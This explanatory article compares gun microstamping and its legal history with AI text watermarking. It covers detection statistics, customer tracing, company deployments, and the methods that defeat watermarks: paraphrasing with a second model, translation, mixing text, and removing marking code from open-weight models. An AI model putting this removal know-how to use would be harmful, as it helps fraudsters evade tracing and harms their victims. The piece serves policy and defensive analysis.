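In February 2026, Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, asked NIST for a technical assessment of microstamping. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, answered on 12 August in a seven-page letter. Cat Outdoors' *A Sharpening Stone Defeats the Tech California Wants on Every New Pistol* gives the fullest account of the letter, and NRA-ILA's *Commerce Dept. Explains Why Unconstitutional Microstamping is Also Ineffective* (2026) quotes it at the greatest length. Both publishers oppose microstamping, and NRA-ILA is the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association.

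NIST had done no microstamping research of its own and had none under way. It reviewed existing work by state agencies, forensic groups and Lizotte, and found "significant disagreement" about whether the technology is viable. It accepted that researchers had recorded legible codes after as many as 2,500 rounds, and noted that the state studies in California and New Jersey had been favourable. But it described legibility as inconsistent, varying with the gun model, the shape of the firing pin and the ammunition. Residue could fill the engraving, repeated strikes and drag could spoil the impression, and rimfire and lacquered cases gave worse results.

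The letter's most important point is that no one has run a large, independent, blind study, in which the people reading the cartridge cases do not know the codes beforehand. Existing studies used few readers, and their firing pins came from a single supplier. NIST wrote that these limits "currently preclude reliable estimates for error rates under real-world conditions". In 2008 Howitt's team had recommended a trial of about 3,000 engraved pins in police guns of many types, which could have supplied much of the missing evidence.

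NIST also reported wide disagreement over cost. Lizotte estimates $3 to $10 per gun in large batches, while industry representatives expect retooling to add more than $200 to the price. Howitt's team had estimated that engraving would cost about $7 to $8 per pin in the first year if every new handgun sold in California needed an engraved pin, and warned that the cost could be much higher if only a few models did. Nobody has estimated the cost of the national database that police would need to look up the codes.

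The gun press has read more into the letter than the quoted passages support. Pew Pew Tactical reports that NIST found microstamping does not produce repeatable, legible codes. Chumbley's team got a complete code on 98% of the cartridge cases fired from the Sig Sauer. NIST's stated objection is that such results vary from gun to gun and that nobody has measured how often examiners would make mistakes. An unmeasured error rate is a good reason not to rely on a microstamp in court, but it matters less when police only want a lead they will check by other means.

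### Thirty seconds with a sharpening stone

An owner can quickly get rid of the code. Howitt's team removed the firing pin from the AMT pistol, rubbed its face on a household sharpening stone for 30 seconds and put it back. None of the next ten cases fired had a legible character or gear notch. The team then tapped the Sig Sauer's pin lightly with a hammer, also for 30 seconds in total. No characters transferred in ten shots, although about a fifth of the gear code still did.

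Damaging the code inside the gun would be extremely difficult, so the owner has to take the firing pin out. Removing and replacing the pin took the team 30 seconds on the Colt 1911 with a small punch, a minute on the AR-15 with no tools, and four and a half minutes on the Ruger, which was the slowest.

Howitt, Tulleners and Beddow had expected the code to be harder to defeat. In *Micro-Marked Firing Pins* (2007), they reasoned that if the marks extended far enough along the pin, removing them all would shorten it until the gun no longer fired. The radial bar code on the side of the tip was a mark of this kind. But the owner only has to remove the marks that reach the primer. Although the AMT's bar code survived the sharpening stone, the pin struck too lightly for the bars to mark the primer, apart from two faint lines on one case out of ten.

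Replacing the pin is even simpler. Firing pins wear out and owners replace them during ordinary maintenance, so an unmarked pin is not necessarily evidence of bad intent. NIST found no realistic way to prevent either kind of modification. Engraving a second code on the breech face would make microstamping harder to defeat, since that part is harder to replace. However, a code there might have to mark the brass of the case instead of the soft primer, which Howitt's team considered a significant problem after seeing how badly the .22 pistol marked brass.

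A gun still has its accidental marks after someone removes the code from its firing pin, and a sharpening stone may add distinctive new scratches to the pin. Police could still link two shootings through NIBIN, and would lose only the connection to the gun's first buyer.

A gun owner who wants to avoid a trace owns the firing pin that makes the mark, and someone who runs an open-weight model is in a similar position. Guns are easier for police in one respect, because each owner has to know about the code and physically change the pin, even if a shop sells unmarked ones. With a model, one skilled person can remove the mark and publish the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it gets an unmarked model without doing any work or even knowing there was a mark.

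### Would offenders bother?

In the Smoking Gun interview, Lizotte responds that few offenders would take the trouble to defeat microstamping. He argues that criminals could already defeat ordinary ballistic comparison by changing their firing pins and altering their barrels, but they usually don't. He presents microstamping as a tool against common criminals and gang violence, not against masterminds.

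Serial numbers offer some evidence that many offenders would not bother to remove a microstamp. Anyone can grind off a serial number, yet ATF completes most of the traces that police request, which would be impossible if most offenders did so. But offenders would have more reason to remove a microstamp. An offender who expects to keep the gun has little reason to worry about its serial number, whereas a microstamp would be left behind at every shooting. Offenders who ignore ballistic comparison might also take more care once a cartridge case could lead to a name.

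Even an intact code leads only to the first retail buyer. NIST cited government research showing that criminals mostly get guns through theft, the underground market, or friends and family. Lizotte replies that the codes would be most useful with these guns. If cartridge cases from many shootings led back to the same shop, buyer or series of burglaries, police could find a corrupt dealer, a theft ring or a straw purchaser (someone who buys guns for others).

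Police looking for a pattern across hundreds of shootings can tolerate losing a third of the codes, provided the losses do not all come from the same traffickers. A single planned murder leaves less room for failure, because police have only one set of cartridge cases and the killer has had time to change the firing pin. Nobody has been able to observe how offenders would respond to microstamping, because manufacturers have not put microstamped guns on the market.

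## What happened when states tried to require microstamping?

California enacted a microstamping requirement in 2007 and replaced it with a new one in 2023. New Jersey and New York passed their own laws in 2022. As of 2026, gun makers still do not sell a microstamped pistol in these states or anywhere else.

### California's first law

California's Unsafe Handgun Act of 1999 limits which handguns dealers may sell. A manufacturer pays a fee and submits each model for laboratory testing, and models that pass go on a state list called the roster. In October 2007, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed a law that added microstamping to the requirements for new semi-automatic models. Each time one of these pistols fired, it would have to stamp its make, model and serial number in two places on the cartridge case.

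California's legislators set a start date of 2010, but the state's Department of Justice first had to certify that more than one manufacturer could use the technology free of patent restrictions. Lizotte and Ohar had offered royalty-free licences, and by 2012 their patent was about to lapse. According to Smoking Gun, which the gun control group Everytown publishes, a gun rights group called the Calguns Foundation then paid a $555 fee to keep the patent in force. Its chairman said this was a lot cheaper than litigation. The patent expired the following year, and the department issued its certificate on 17 May 2013.

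Smoking Gun describes the certificate as a finding that microstamping was viable, but the certificate covered only patents. According to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2023), the state later conceded that it had not confirmed the technology was available. The rule therefore took effect without any official check that a manufacturer could comply.

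### Why manufacturers could refuse

The law exempted pistols already on the roster. Manufacturers could keep selling them as long as they paid an annual fee and the guns did not fail a retest. Police could buy pistols not on the roster, so manufacturers could refuse to microstamp and still sell to them. In January 2014, Smith & Wesson announced that it "does not and will not include microstamping in its firearms" and that it would therefore sell fewer guns in California. No manufacturer complied, and for a decade no new semi-automatic model joined the roster.

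The number of pistols on the list fell from 953 when the rule took effect in 2013 to 497 in November 2020, according to NSSF. Nearly all of the fall came in the first four years, since state figures cited by McKeown (2018), in *Pena v. Lindley*, put the number at 496 by March 2017. The whole list, including revolvers, then grew from 744 handguns in 2017 to 832 in 2023. It could grow without any new pistol design because the rule did not cover revolvers, and a new colour or finish on an old pistol counts as a separate listing.

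McKeown also points out that a model can leave the roster because nobody paid the renewal fee, so the age of the designs is better evidence of the law's effect. By 2023, Californians buying a handgun in a shop were largely choosing among models more than sixteen years old. They could buy newer pistols second-hand, but one buyer testified that these cost two or three times as much as a new one in another state.

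In September 2020, legislators cut the requirement from two marks to one. This removed the harder part, since the second mark might have had to go on brass. But the same law required the state to remove three older pistols from the roster for every new one it added, which gave manufacturers a new reason not to submit any, and they still submitted none.

### What the courts decided

NSSF sued in state court, arguing that nobody could comply with the rule. The California Supreme Court ordered judgment for the state in June 2018, noting that the plaintiffs had not challenged the department's certificate itself.

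Ivan Pena, several other gun buyers and two gun rights groups argued in federal court that the rule violated the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected their claim in August 2018. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a reasonable fit between a law and an important public goal. California therefore had to show that its evidence fairly supported the legislature's decision, not that microstamping worked well. The state cited a figure of 96% accuracy, public demonstrations with seven police departments, and Lizotte's testimony.

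Writing for the majority, McKeown concluded that manufacturers could meet the standard but "have chosen not to". She compared them to the carmakers who once protested that airbags were not ready. Judge Jay Bybee dissented on microstamping and would have sent the question back to the lower court. He noted that the state's testing protocol was demanding and that, according to the plaintiffs, it acted as a ban on new handguns.

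The Supreme Court changed the test in 2022, in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. A state must now show that a gun regulation is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulating firearms, and the law's usefulness in solving crimes can't make up for a lack of historical precedent. Applying the new test in *Boland v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California blocked the microstamping rule in March 2023. Cormac Carney, the judge who decided the case, also blocked older requirements that pistols have a device showing when they are loaded and another that stops them firing when the magazine is out. A second federal injunction followed in April, in *Renna v. Becerra*, and also covered the rule about removing three older pistols.

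Carney wrote that microstamping on a broad scale was "simply not technologically feasible and commercially practical". He and McKeown were responding to much the same fact, that no manufacturer had made a microstamped pistol for sale or was known to be trying. McKeown thought this showed that manufacturers were unwilling to make one, while Carney thought it showed that they were unable to. It doesn't settle the question, because we can't tell whether a manufacturer would have succeeded if it never tried.

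California appealed but asked for only a partial stay of Carney's order, according to the *Boland v. Bonta* docket maintained by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Michel Lawyers. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the two older requirements and left the microstamping rule blocked. It had not decided the appeal by early September 2026.

New pistols have since begun to reach the roster. The California Rifle & Pistol Association (CRPA), one of the plaintiffs, reports in *New Handguns Added to California Roster Pursuant to Boland v. Bonta* (2026) that the state added 25 semi-automatic models on 3 September 2026, 20 of them from Smith & Wesson. CRPA warns that the roster would freeze again if the courts lifted the injunction. Microstamping now looks unlikely to cause another freeze, because California has removed the requirement from the Unsafe Handgun Act.

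### The replacement law

Senate Bill 452, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023, moved microstamping into rules separate from the roster. From 1 January 2028, dealers may sell a semi-automatic pistol made or delivered to them after that date only if it is certified as able to microstamp. Older designs lose their exemption. A gunsmith or dealer can install an engraved pin and provide the certificate, so manufacturers can no longer keep marked pistols off the market by refusing to make them.

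The sales rule takes effect only if the state first finds that the pins work and that people can buy them. The California Department of Justice's *Senate Bill (SB) 452 Microstamping* sets out the stages.

| Stage | Deadline | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether engraved pins can mark cartridge cases | Investigation to start by 1 March 2025 | Positive finding on 18 July 2025 |
| Issue performance standards for pins | 1 September 2025 | Standards now in state regulations |
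| Start accepting licence applications from pin makers | 1 January 2026 | Procedure in place, no licence announced |
| Give grants or contracts to licensed pin makers | 1 July 2026 | None announced by early August |
| Decide whether pins or microstamped pistols are commercially available | 1 July 2027 | Still to come |
| Sales rule begins | 1 January 2028 | Depends on the 2027 decision |

The July 2026 deadline appears to have passed without action. Edwards (2026) infers this from the lack of an announcement, reasoning that the attorney general usually publicises his work on gun control (*California Microstamping Deadline Quietly Passes. What Happens Next?*, a column on a pro-gun website). The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Edwards also notes that the law sets no penalty for missing the deadline, and does not say that a missed deadline would postpone the 2028 start.

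The order of the stages may explain the silence. The law, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets the department give this money only to licensed pin makers. To get a licence, a company must send samples to a certified laboratory, which fires them in a pistol and reports the results to the state. If no company has passed, the department has nobody to pay. Few companies are likely to apply. In a letter to a Massachusetts commission, Everytown (2025) wrote that it knew of only one company with equipment ready to use, Lizotte's firm TACLABS. Gun manufacturers may make their own pins without a licence, but they have shown no interest.

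One willing supplier could be enough for the 2027 decision. The department has to find either that licensed companies sell pins at "commercially reasonable prices" or that microstamped pistols are readily available. In Everytown's description of how the first option might work, a dealer would remove the pins from a batch of new pistols and mail them to a certified vendor. The vendor would engrave each pin, which TACLABS says takes about a minute, and send it back. The dealer would then reinstall the pins and record each code with the pistol's serial number.

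SB 452 also makes it a crime to modify a pistol or firing pin with the intent to prevent a microstamp, according to LegiScan's *CA SB452*. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent, and a replaced pin alone is not enough to prove it.

The new rule may face the same constitutional challenge as the old one, since Carney's decision depended on historical precedent and SB 452 does not supply any. But the state would have a better answer to the complaint that it prevents buyers from getting modern pistols, because a dealer could fit an engraved pin to a new design.

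### What the states meant by "viable"

California's 2025 finding was narrow. SB 452 required the department to investigate whether an engraved pin, once installed, can produce a microstamp on a spent case, and the department found that it can. The investigation did not have to cover whether owners could easily remove the code. It also did not have to cover price, which the law leaves to the 2027 decision. The performance standards go further by requiring pin makers to show that a representative sample of their pins marks cases legibly "with reasonable reliability", including after repeated firing.

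New Jersey made a similar distinction. Its attorney general set seven criteria that a pistol must meet before the state will list it as microstamping-enabled. According to the New Jersey Office of the Attorney General, its 2024 viability investigation considered only two: whether a pistol can leave a mark that police can readily link to it, and whether it does so regularly. The office would assess the other five, which include the pistol's reliability and its safety when mishandled, once a manufacturer submitted a model. When the state publicly asked for pistols to test, only TACLABS responded.

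A finding that microstamping is technically feasible is a sensible first step, since a state has no reason to study the price of something that doesn't work. But it doesn't show that a mandate would help police, and supporters sometimes cite it as if it did. The same caution applies to AI laws that require marks where they are "technically feasible".

### New Jersey's incentives and New York's conditions

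New Jersey will require each dealer to offer at least one microstamped pistol for sale once the state's roster includes a model and the attorney general certifies that such guns are commercially available. Other pistols do not need an engraved pin. Buyers of microstamped pistols get an instant rebate of 10% of the price, up to $30. But a pistol can join the roster only if its manufacturer, or an authorised distributor or dealer, submits it or agrees to the submission. The industry can therefore prevent the dealer requirement from taking effect by keeping its pistols off the roster.

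New York's law is closer to SB 452. State officials must investigate the technology, and four years after they certify it as viable, dealers may no longer sell pistols without it. As in California, private vendors or state officials could install the pins if manufacturers refuse.

It is unclear whether New York's four years have begun. Everytown stated in a letter of 11 June 2025 that New York, New Jersey and California had all established that microstamping was viable. California did not publish its finding until five weeks later, so the letter is weak evidence about New York. If New York had certified the technology by the date of the letter, its sales rule would start no later than June 2029.

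### Three dollars or two hundred?

The low cost estimate of $3 to $10 a gun comes from Lizotte, whose company makes the engraving machines. He gave it in a declaration for the state in the *Pena* case, and the Ninth Circuit cited it as California's evidence. Anyone who cites the court for this figure is still relying on the inventor. Laser Light Technologies, an engraving firm, estimated even less, at $0.50 to $3.

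NSSF, the firearm industry's trade group, puts the cost increase at "well over $200 per gun". It argues that manufacturers would have to adapt the process to each model. Engineers did optimise the firing pins for each pistol in the most successful tests, so this is a real cost, but NSSF's fact sheet does not show how it arrived at $200.

Lizotte's and NSSF's estimates may count different costs. Suppose engraving a pin costs $10 and adapting a model to microstamping costs $1 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. A manufacturer that sold 100,000 of that model would spend $20 a gun, while one that sold 5,000 would spend $210. Microstamping could therefore cost much more per gun for niche pistols than for popular ones. New Jersey's rebate would more than cover Lizotte's estimate, but it would cover at most 15% of NSSF's.

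Neither figure is a good guide to what SB 452 would cost if manufacturers continue to refuse. Dealers would pay for labour and postage on every pistol but avoid the cost of retooling a factory. Pins engraved this way might also mark less clearly if nobody has adapted them to the pistol model.

### How slowly marked guns would spread

Even a mandate that everyone obeyed would take years to help police, because it would not change the pistols people already own. The marked share would grow at a rate that depends on annual sales relative to that existing stock. Suppose dealers sell one new pistol each year for every 25 that people own when the rule starts, every new pistol is marked, and no old ones leave circulation. If *r* is that ratio, 0.04, the marked share after *t* years is *rt*/(1 + *rt*), or 17% after five years, 29% after ten and 50% after 25. If dealers sold one for every ten, half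 of all pistols would be marked after ten years.

The share of crime guns with a code would be lower still, because these laws cover only pistols. Smoking Gun cites ATF figures showing that 68% of the guns police recovered and traced from 2017 to 2021 were semi-automatic pistols. If pistols used in crime had the same mix of ages as other pistols, about a fifth of traced guns would be microstamped after ten years at the slower rate. Guns from states without a mandate and replaced firing pins would lower that share. It would be higher if offenders tend to use newer pistols. SB 452 might also cover second-hand pistols that dealers take in after 2028, which would make the share grow faster.

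California's first microstamping law exempted every pistol design already on sale. Manufacturers submitted no new designs, so the share of marked pistols stayed at zero.

A rule that covered only newly released open-weight models would likewise leave older ones in circulation. Those models do not wear out and anyone can copy them, so the unmarked stock would never shrink. Most users would probably move to newer, more capable models within a year or two, much faster than gun owners replace pistols, but a fraudster whose old model writes convincing messages would not need to upgrade.

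### Why has it taken so long?

The patent condition explains the initial delay, from 2010 to 2013, and the injunction and SB 452's own timetable explain the delay since March 2023. The delay from 2013 to 2023 is harder to explain.

Immature technology partly explains why manufacturers did not adopt microstamping, especially before 2020, because the law then required two marks and most of the successful tests had involved only the firing pin. It is a less convincing explanation for later years, since researchers had already read complete codes on more than 90% of cartridge cases from two ordinary pistols. If the technology had been the only obstacle, some manufacturers would probably have tried it and reported what went wrong. Their declarations in *Pena* lacked detail, as even the dissenting judge acknowledged, and the evidence indicated that they had no plans to try.

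The industry's opposition is well documented. Smith & Wesson publicly announced its refusal and promised to work with the NRA and NSSF against the law. But manufacturers were willing to redesign pistols for California once microstamping was no longer required, since the 25 models added in September 2026 had to meet the state's two older requirements, which were still in force. This willingness is consistent with both a belief that microstamping is unworkable and opposition on principle, so it does not show which motivated them.

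Whatever manufacturers' reasons for opposing California's microstamping requirement, the best explanation for why they kept holding out is that the law let them go on selling hundreds of older pistols. By refusing to comply, they lost only the sales of new models. The first company to comply would have paid for the engineering and undermined the industry's claim that compliance was impossible. Opposition alone does not usually defeat a product rule; carmakers, for example, resisted airbags but eventually fitted them.

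SB 452 will test this explanation if the sales rule takes effect, because a manufacturer that refuses to adopt microstamping in 2028 will have to rely on dealers and gunsmiths to make its pistols legal to sell. The technology will be tested earlier, because a pin maker's samples must pass a certified laboratory's tests before the state can license the maker.

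## How can a watermark show which model or user produced an output?

A microstamp is a code that an examiner can read off a single cartridge case. A text watermark is instead a slight excess of certain words. The excess is too small to notice in any one sentence, so a detector counts those words across a whole passage.

### Counting green words

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. About 200 tokens make 150 words of English. In 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a watermark that later researchers still use as a starting point:

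1. Before the model picks each token, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding token into a function that splits the vocabulary, seemingly at random, into a green part and a red part.
2. The software slightly raises the probability of every green token, and the model picks as usual.
3. Later, a detector with the same key repeats the split at each position and counts the green tokens. It does not need to run the model.

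People who write without the key land on green tokens only by luck. The detector calculates how far the count exceeds luck:

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and g is the green share of the vocabulary. The result, z, is in standard deviations. In a passage of 200 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, chance alone would produce about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. An unmarked passage of that length would contain 90 or more green tokens about once in 1.5 billion times.

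A high score means that the text probably came from software using that key. A company that gives each of its models a separate key can therefore tell which one wrote a passage. But an investigator with an anonymous message does not know which company to ask. In a study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, Puccetti (2026) suggests a central verifier that would send a text to every participating company's detector. Each extra detector would add another chance of a false match.

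### Why short or predictable text carries little signal

Raising the odds of green words slightly changes what the model writes. Other methods leave each word's probability unchanged and change only the source of the randomness. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains the best known of these, which Aaronson and Kirchner devised. The software uses the key and the last few tokens to compute a pseudo-random number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still picked with probability p. But the picked tokens tend to have high values of R, and a detector with the key can check for this by adding up −ln(1 − R) across the passage.

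In unmarked text, each token adds 1 to this total on average. In marked text it adds more, especially when the model was uncertain. If two tokens were equally likely, the chosen one adds 1.5 on average. If one token had a 99% probability, the average is only about 1.05, because the model would almost always have picked that token regardless of the key. It would take about 64 choices between equally likely tokens to put the expected total four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, and nearly 7,000 choices if one token had a 99% probability each time.

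When a model writes code, one option is often much more likely than the others, because changing a single term may break the program. Anthropic therefore expects less watermarking in code than in most prose, and expects more of it in parts of the code where the wording can vary, such as comments. Facts and sums also leave little room for a watermark, as does proofreading, because nearly all the words in a proofread text are the human author's.

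This makes harmful outputs harder to trace, because malicious code is often predictable and many fraudulent messages are only a few sentences long. The EU's code of practice on marking AI content excludes text under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University. Investigators could pool several messages from one sender, much as an examiner can combine cartridge cases from one gun. Ten messages of 40 tokens would then count as one passage of 400. But this works only if the messages differ. If a fraudster sends the same 40-token message to ten victims, investigators still have only 40 tokens of evidence.

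### From the model to the user

A provider could give each customer a separate key, as Nemecek and colleagues pointed out, and find which customer generated a passage by trying every key. But more keys produce more false matches, just as more guns on file produced more false candidates in reference databases. At a threshold of z = 4, the usual approximation gives an unmarked text a 1 in 31,600 chance of matching any one key. With a million customers, the provider should expect about 32 false matches for every text it checks. An exact count for 200 tokens gives nearly twice as many, because the approximation underestimates how often high scores occur.

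The provider can avoid this by raising the threshold to roughly z = 5.6, which keeps the chance of any false match among a million keys to about 1%. The passage with 90 green tokens would still clear it. If 45% of tokens are green, as in that passage, a typical text needs about 75 tokens to reach z = 4, the threshold for recognising the model, and about 147 to reach z = 5.6, the threshold for identifying one customer among a million.

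A multi-bit watermark avoids the search by writing an account number into the text. Twenty binary digits, or bits, can distinguish just over a million accounts. The key assigns each token to one of these bits. If the bit is 0, the software favours one half of the vocabulary at that position, and if it is 1, the other half. A detector recovers each bit by checking whether more of its tokens come from the halves favoured for 0 or for 1.

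In a message of 200 tokens, each bit gets only about 10 votes. If 70% of tokens fall in the favoured half, the vote would go wrong for about 10% of bits, and the detector would read all 20 correctly only 12% of the time. Microstamping has the same weakness, since one illegible character spoils an eight-character code. With 800 tokens, the detector would read all 20 bits correctly 92% of the time. Trying a million separate keys makes better use of a short text, because every token counts towards every test, but it takes far more computing.

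Designers can also add redundant bits that let a detector find and correct some of its errors. *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* (2024) describes text watermarks built this way. Extra bits also make a misreading less likely to point to an innocent customer, as random codes do in microstamping. A million accounts would use nearly every 20-bit number, but only about one in a million 40-bit numbers.

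Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen not to use their text watermarks to identify customers. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and doesn't name the user or reveal any prompt (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Puccetti considers marks that carry longer messages outside the scope of the EU's marking rule, because the rule requires only that AI-generated text be identifiable as such. An investigator who gets a match from either company's detector would still have to ask that company which account was responsible.

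### Images and audio have more room

A one-megapixel colour image has three million colour values, and software can change many of them invisibly. A watermark could spread each bit of a 20-bit account number over 150,000 of these values, compared with 10 tokens per bit in a short text message. Audio also has plenty of room for a watermark, since a recording contains tens of thousands of measurements a second.

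SynthID, a family of watermarks from Google DeepMind, hides a signal in a picture's pixels, a video's frames or a recording's sound wave. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes the signal as recoverable after someone has cropped, compressed, filtered or screenshotted the file. Ordinary users make these changes when they share pictures. They share text by copying and pasting it, which leaves a watermark in the words intact, but they also rewrite text more often than they redraw pictures.

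SynthID's text version works very differently from the other versions. It marks text through word choice, picking each token through a tournament between candidates in which numbers derived from the key decide the winners.

### What companies use in 2026

Google has the widest deployment. It says more than 180 billion items carry SynthID, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026). That figure counts marked files and doesn't measure how often the detector finds the mark. On 7 October 2026 Google opened the detector to the public for images, video and audio. It covers four companies (Rijo, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, 2026), and Romero expects Apple's models to be added soon (*Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, 2026).

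| Company | Text | Images, video and audio | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID in all three | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
| OpenAI | Its own textGrain, for EU users of ChatGPT and Codex and for API customers who opt in | Watermarks in images and audio, with SynthID in images since May 2026 | Anyone for images and audio, approved researchers for text |
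| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide, starting with new models | Signed metadata on supported image files | Most people could not check text as of 20 November |

*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) gives the date in Anthropic's row. Anthropic has promised a detection service. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it would introduce its text watermark over the following weeks.

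Companies have published less about accuracy than about deployment. OpenAI's textGrain detected the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Anthropic had published no error rates when The Next Web (2026) covered its watermark in August.

On 2 December 2026, the French company Mistral reported better figures in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. Its method caught 91–95% of marked 256-token responses at a target false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's rate. Mistral also ran SynthID-Text, textGrain and Meta's TextSeal on the same task, and each caught fewer. This comparison is more informative than comparing Mistral's figure with OpenAI's, because the two companies used different passages, but Mistral chose the test on which its method did best.

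All of these error rates are too high for identifying a customer. Even at 0.1%, a search through a million keys would produce about 1,000 false matches. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a 1% rate is unlikely to be good enough even for recognising AI text in uses such as spam detection or education.

OpenAI said it kept its text detector off the public web because of the risk of false positives and missed watermarks. Keeping a detector private also makes a watermark harder to remove, because anyone with unlimited queries can test whether an edit has removed it. Google's detector is public, but Google bars bulk queries. Without a public detector, though, a bank or a local police force can't check a suspicious message for itself.

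### How much editing does a watermark survive?

In the green-list method, the split at each position depends on the token before it, so changing one token spoils the evidence at two positions. Other schemes use a longer window of preceding tokens, and a token then counts as evidence only if its whole window is intact. If someone changes a quarter of a passage's tokens at random, a one-token window leaves 56% of positions usable, and the earlier score of 6.5 falls to about 3.7. A three-token window leaves 32% usable, and the score falls to about 2.1, too low to detect the watermark even at a 1% false positive rate.

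OpenAI's tests found a similarly steep fall, with detection of its watermark dropping to 17% after changes to 25% of the words, according to Rijo. Few people would casually change that many words by hand, because it takes some work and can make the prose clumsy. But another model can easily reword the text, and rewording or translating it mostly removes the watermark.

Designers can make a watermark more resistant to editing. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) proposes matching the text against one long sequence of random numbers instead of deriving each number from the preceding words, so that changing one word doesn't disrupt the watermark in nearby words. But Puccetti found that watermarks that survive heavy editing are easier to forge, because someone can alter the message and leave the provider's watermark in place. Puccetti also found that watermarks nobody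 can forge are easy to remove.

Mixing marked text with other writing also weakens the signal. If someone pastes the 200-token passage into an unmarked document ten times as long, random variation in the rest of the text obscures the extra green tokens, and the score for the whole document falls from 6.5 to about 2.0. Sander and colleagues do better by searching for the marked stretches within a document, which they can still find confidently when those stretches make up only a tenth of the text. The detector has to allow for the number of stretches it tries, since each one adds a chance of a false match.

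*Watermark under Fire* (2024) tested how well ten text watermarks, including SynthID-Text, survive typos, synonym swaps, mixing with other text, paraphrase and translation. The watermarks ranked in much the same order of robustness across models and datasets. A watermark's design therefore seems to matter more than the model, so a provider can't count on a better model to make a weak watermark robust.

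Paraphrase and translation are the most serious threats to a watermark because they replace many words at once but keep the meaning. Research cited in *Watermarking Language Models with Error Correcting Codes* found that translating a text into another language and back often removes the mark. Anthropic accepts that light editing will probably leave some of its watermark and that a complete rewrite will remove it. If the offender uses a second hosted model for the rewrite, that model may add its own watermark. Investigators would then trace the text to a different company, whose records might still lead to the offender. A model running on the offender's own computer does not have to add a watermark.

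### Can any watermark withstand a determined attacker?

Better engineering may not stop attackers from removing watermarks. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. The paper proves that no strong watermark is possible, given two main assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether an altered output is still as good as the original. Second, the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and enough of these changes in a row could lead to almost any other good output.

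An attacker in this position repeatedly makes small changes to the text and discards any that make it worse. Eventually the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same request. A detector with a low false positive rate must classify nearly all of those answers as unmarked, or it would flag text by people who never used the model. So it will almost certainly classify the altered text as unmarked too.

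The attacker does not need the key and can use a weaker model than the one that wrote the text, because recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarks for language models, including the green-list method, and on watermarks for models that handle images. It removed all of them with only minor loss of quality. They expect the attack's assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

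The proof depends on those assumptions, which hold better for some outputs than for others. Judging whether a long technical document is still correct after hundreds of small changes may be nearly as hard as writing it. A request with only a few good answers, such as an exact calculation, leaves little room to change the text without making it worse. But this second exception does little to help providers, because text with so few alternatives can hold little of a watermark.

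*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) seems to contradict the proof. It describes a watermark that stays detectable in sufficiently unpredictable text even after someone alters it, and that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish from ordinary output. Both results can be true because the guarantee covers a limited amount of alteration, while Zhang's attacker may keep going until none of the original wording is left. In practice, whether the watermark survives depends on how much an offender can alter the text, and a second model makes extensive alteration easy.

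Anthropic responds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point for a teacher who wants to know whether a student did the writing, but it doesn't help someone who has lost money to a fraudulent message. The rewritten message does the same harm, and it no longer carries the watermark that pointed to the first model.

Lizotte's defence of microstamping, that few criminals would bother to defeat it, also applies to watermarks, since many people will copy text straight out of a chat window. But a fraud operation that sends thousands of messages can set up its software once to rewrite them all. The watermark is therefore most likely to fail against the senders who cause the most harm.

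## Can a watermark survive in a model whose weights anyone can change?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run the software that adds their watermarks, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the watermarking software. Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, is an early example. Its developers supplied a script that hid the text "StableDiffusionV1" in the pixels of each picture. The script added this mark after the model had finished the picture, so a user could remove the mark by deleting a line of code. Other programmers soon wrote their own software for running the model and decided for themselves whether to include the mark.

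A weight-embedded watermark avoids this weakness, because the user has to change the model itself to remove it.

### Training a model to mark its own text

The most common method is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another. The teacher is a model running with an ordinary green-list watermark. The developer adjusts the weights of a second copy, the student, until its word probabilities match the teacher's. The student then favours green words without any extra software, and the developer detects the watermark by counting them as usual.

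The student learns the rule imperfectly. *PRO* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the green list changing arbitrarily with the preceding words, which forces the student to memorise many unrelated associations. In its experiments, the student could learn a list that depended on one preceding token, but when the list depended on two, the detector did barely better than guessing. Distillation also needs about 320,000 samples of marked text, according to *WAPITI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

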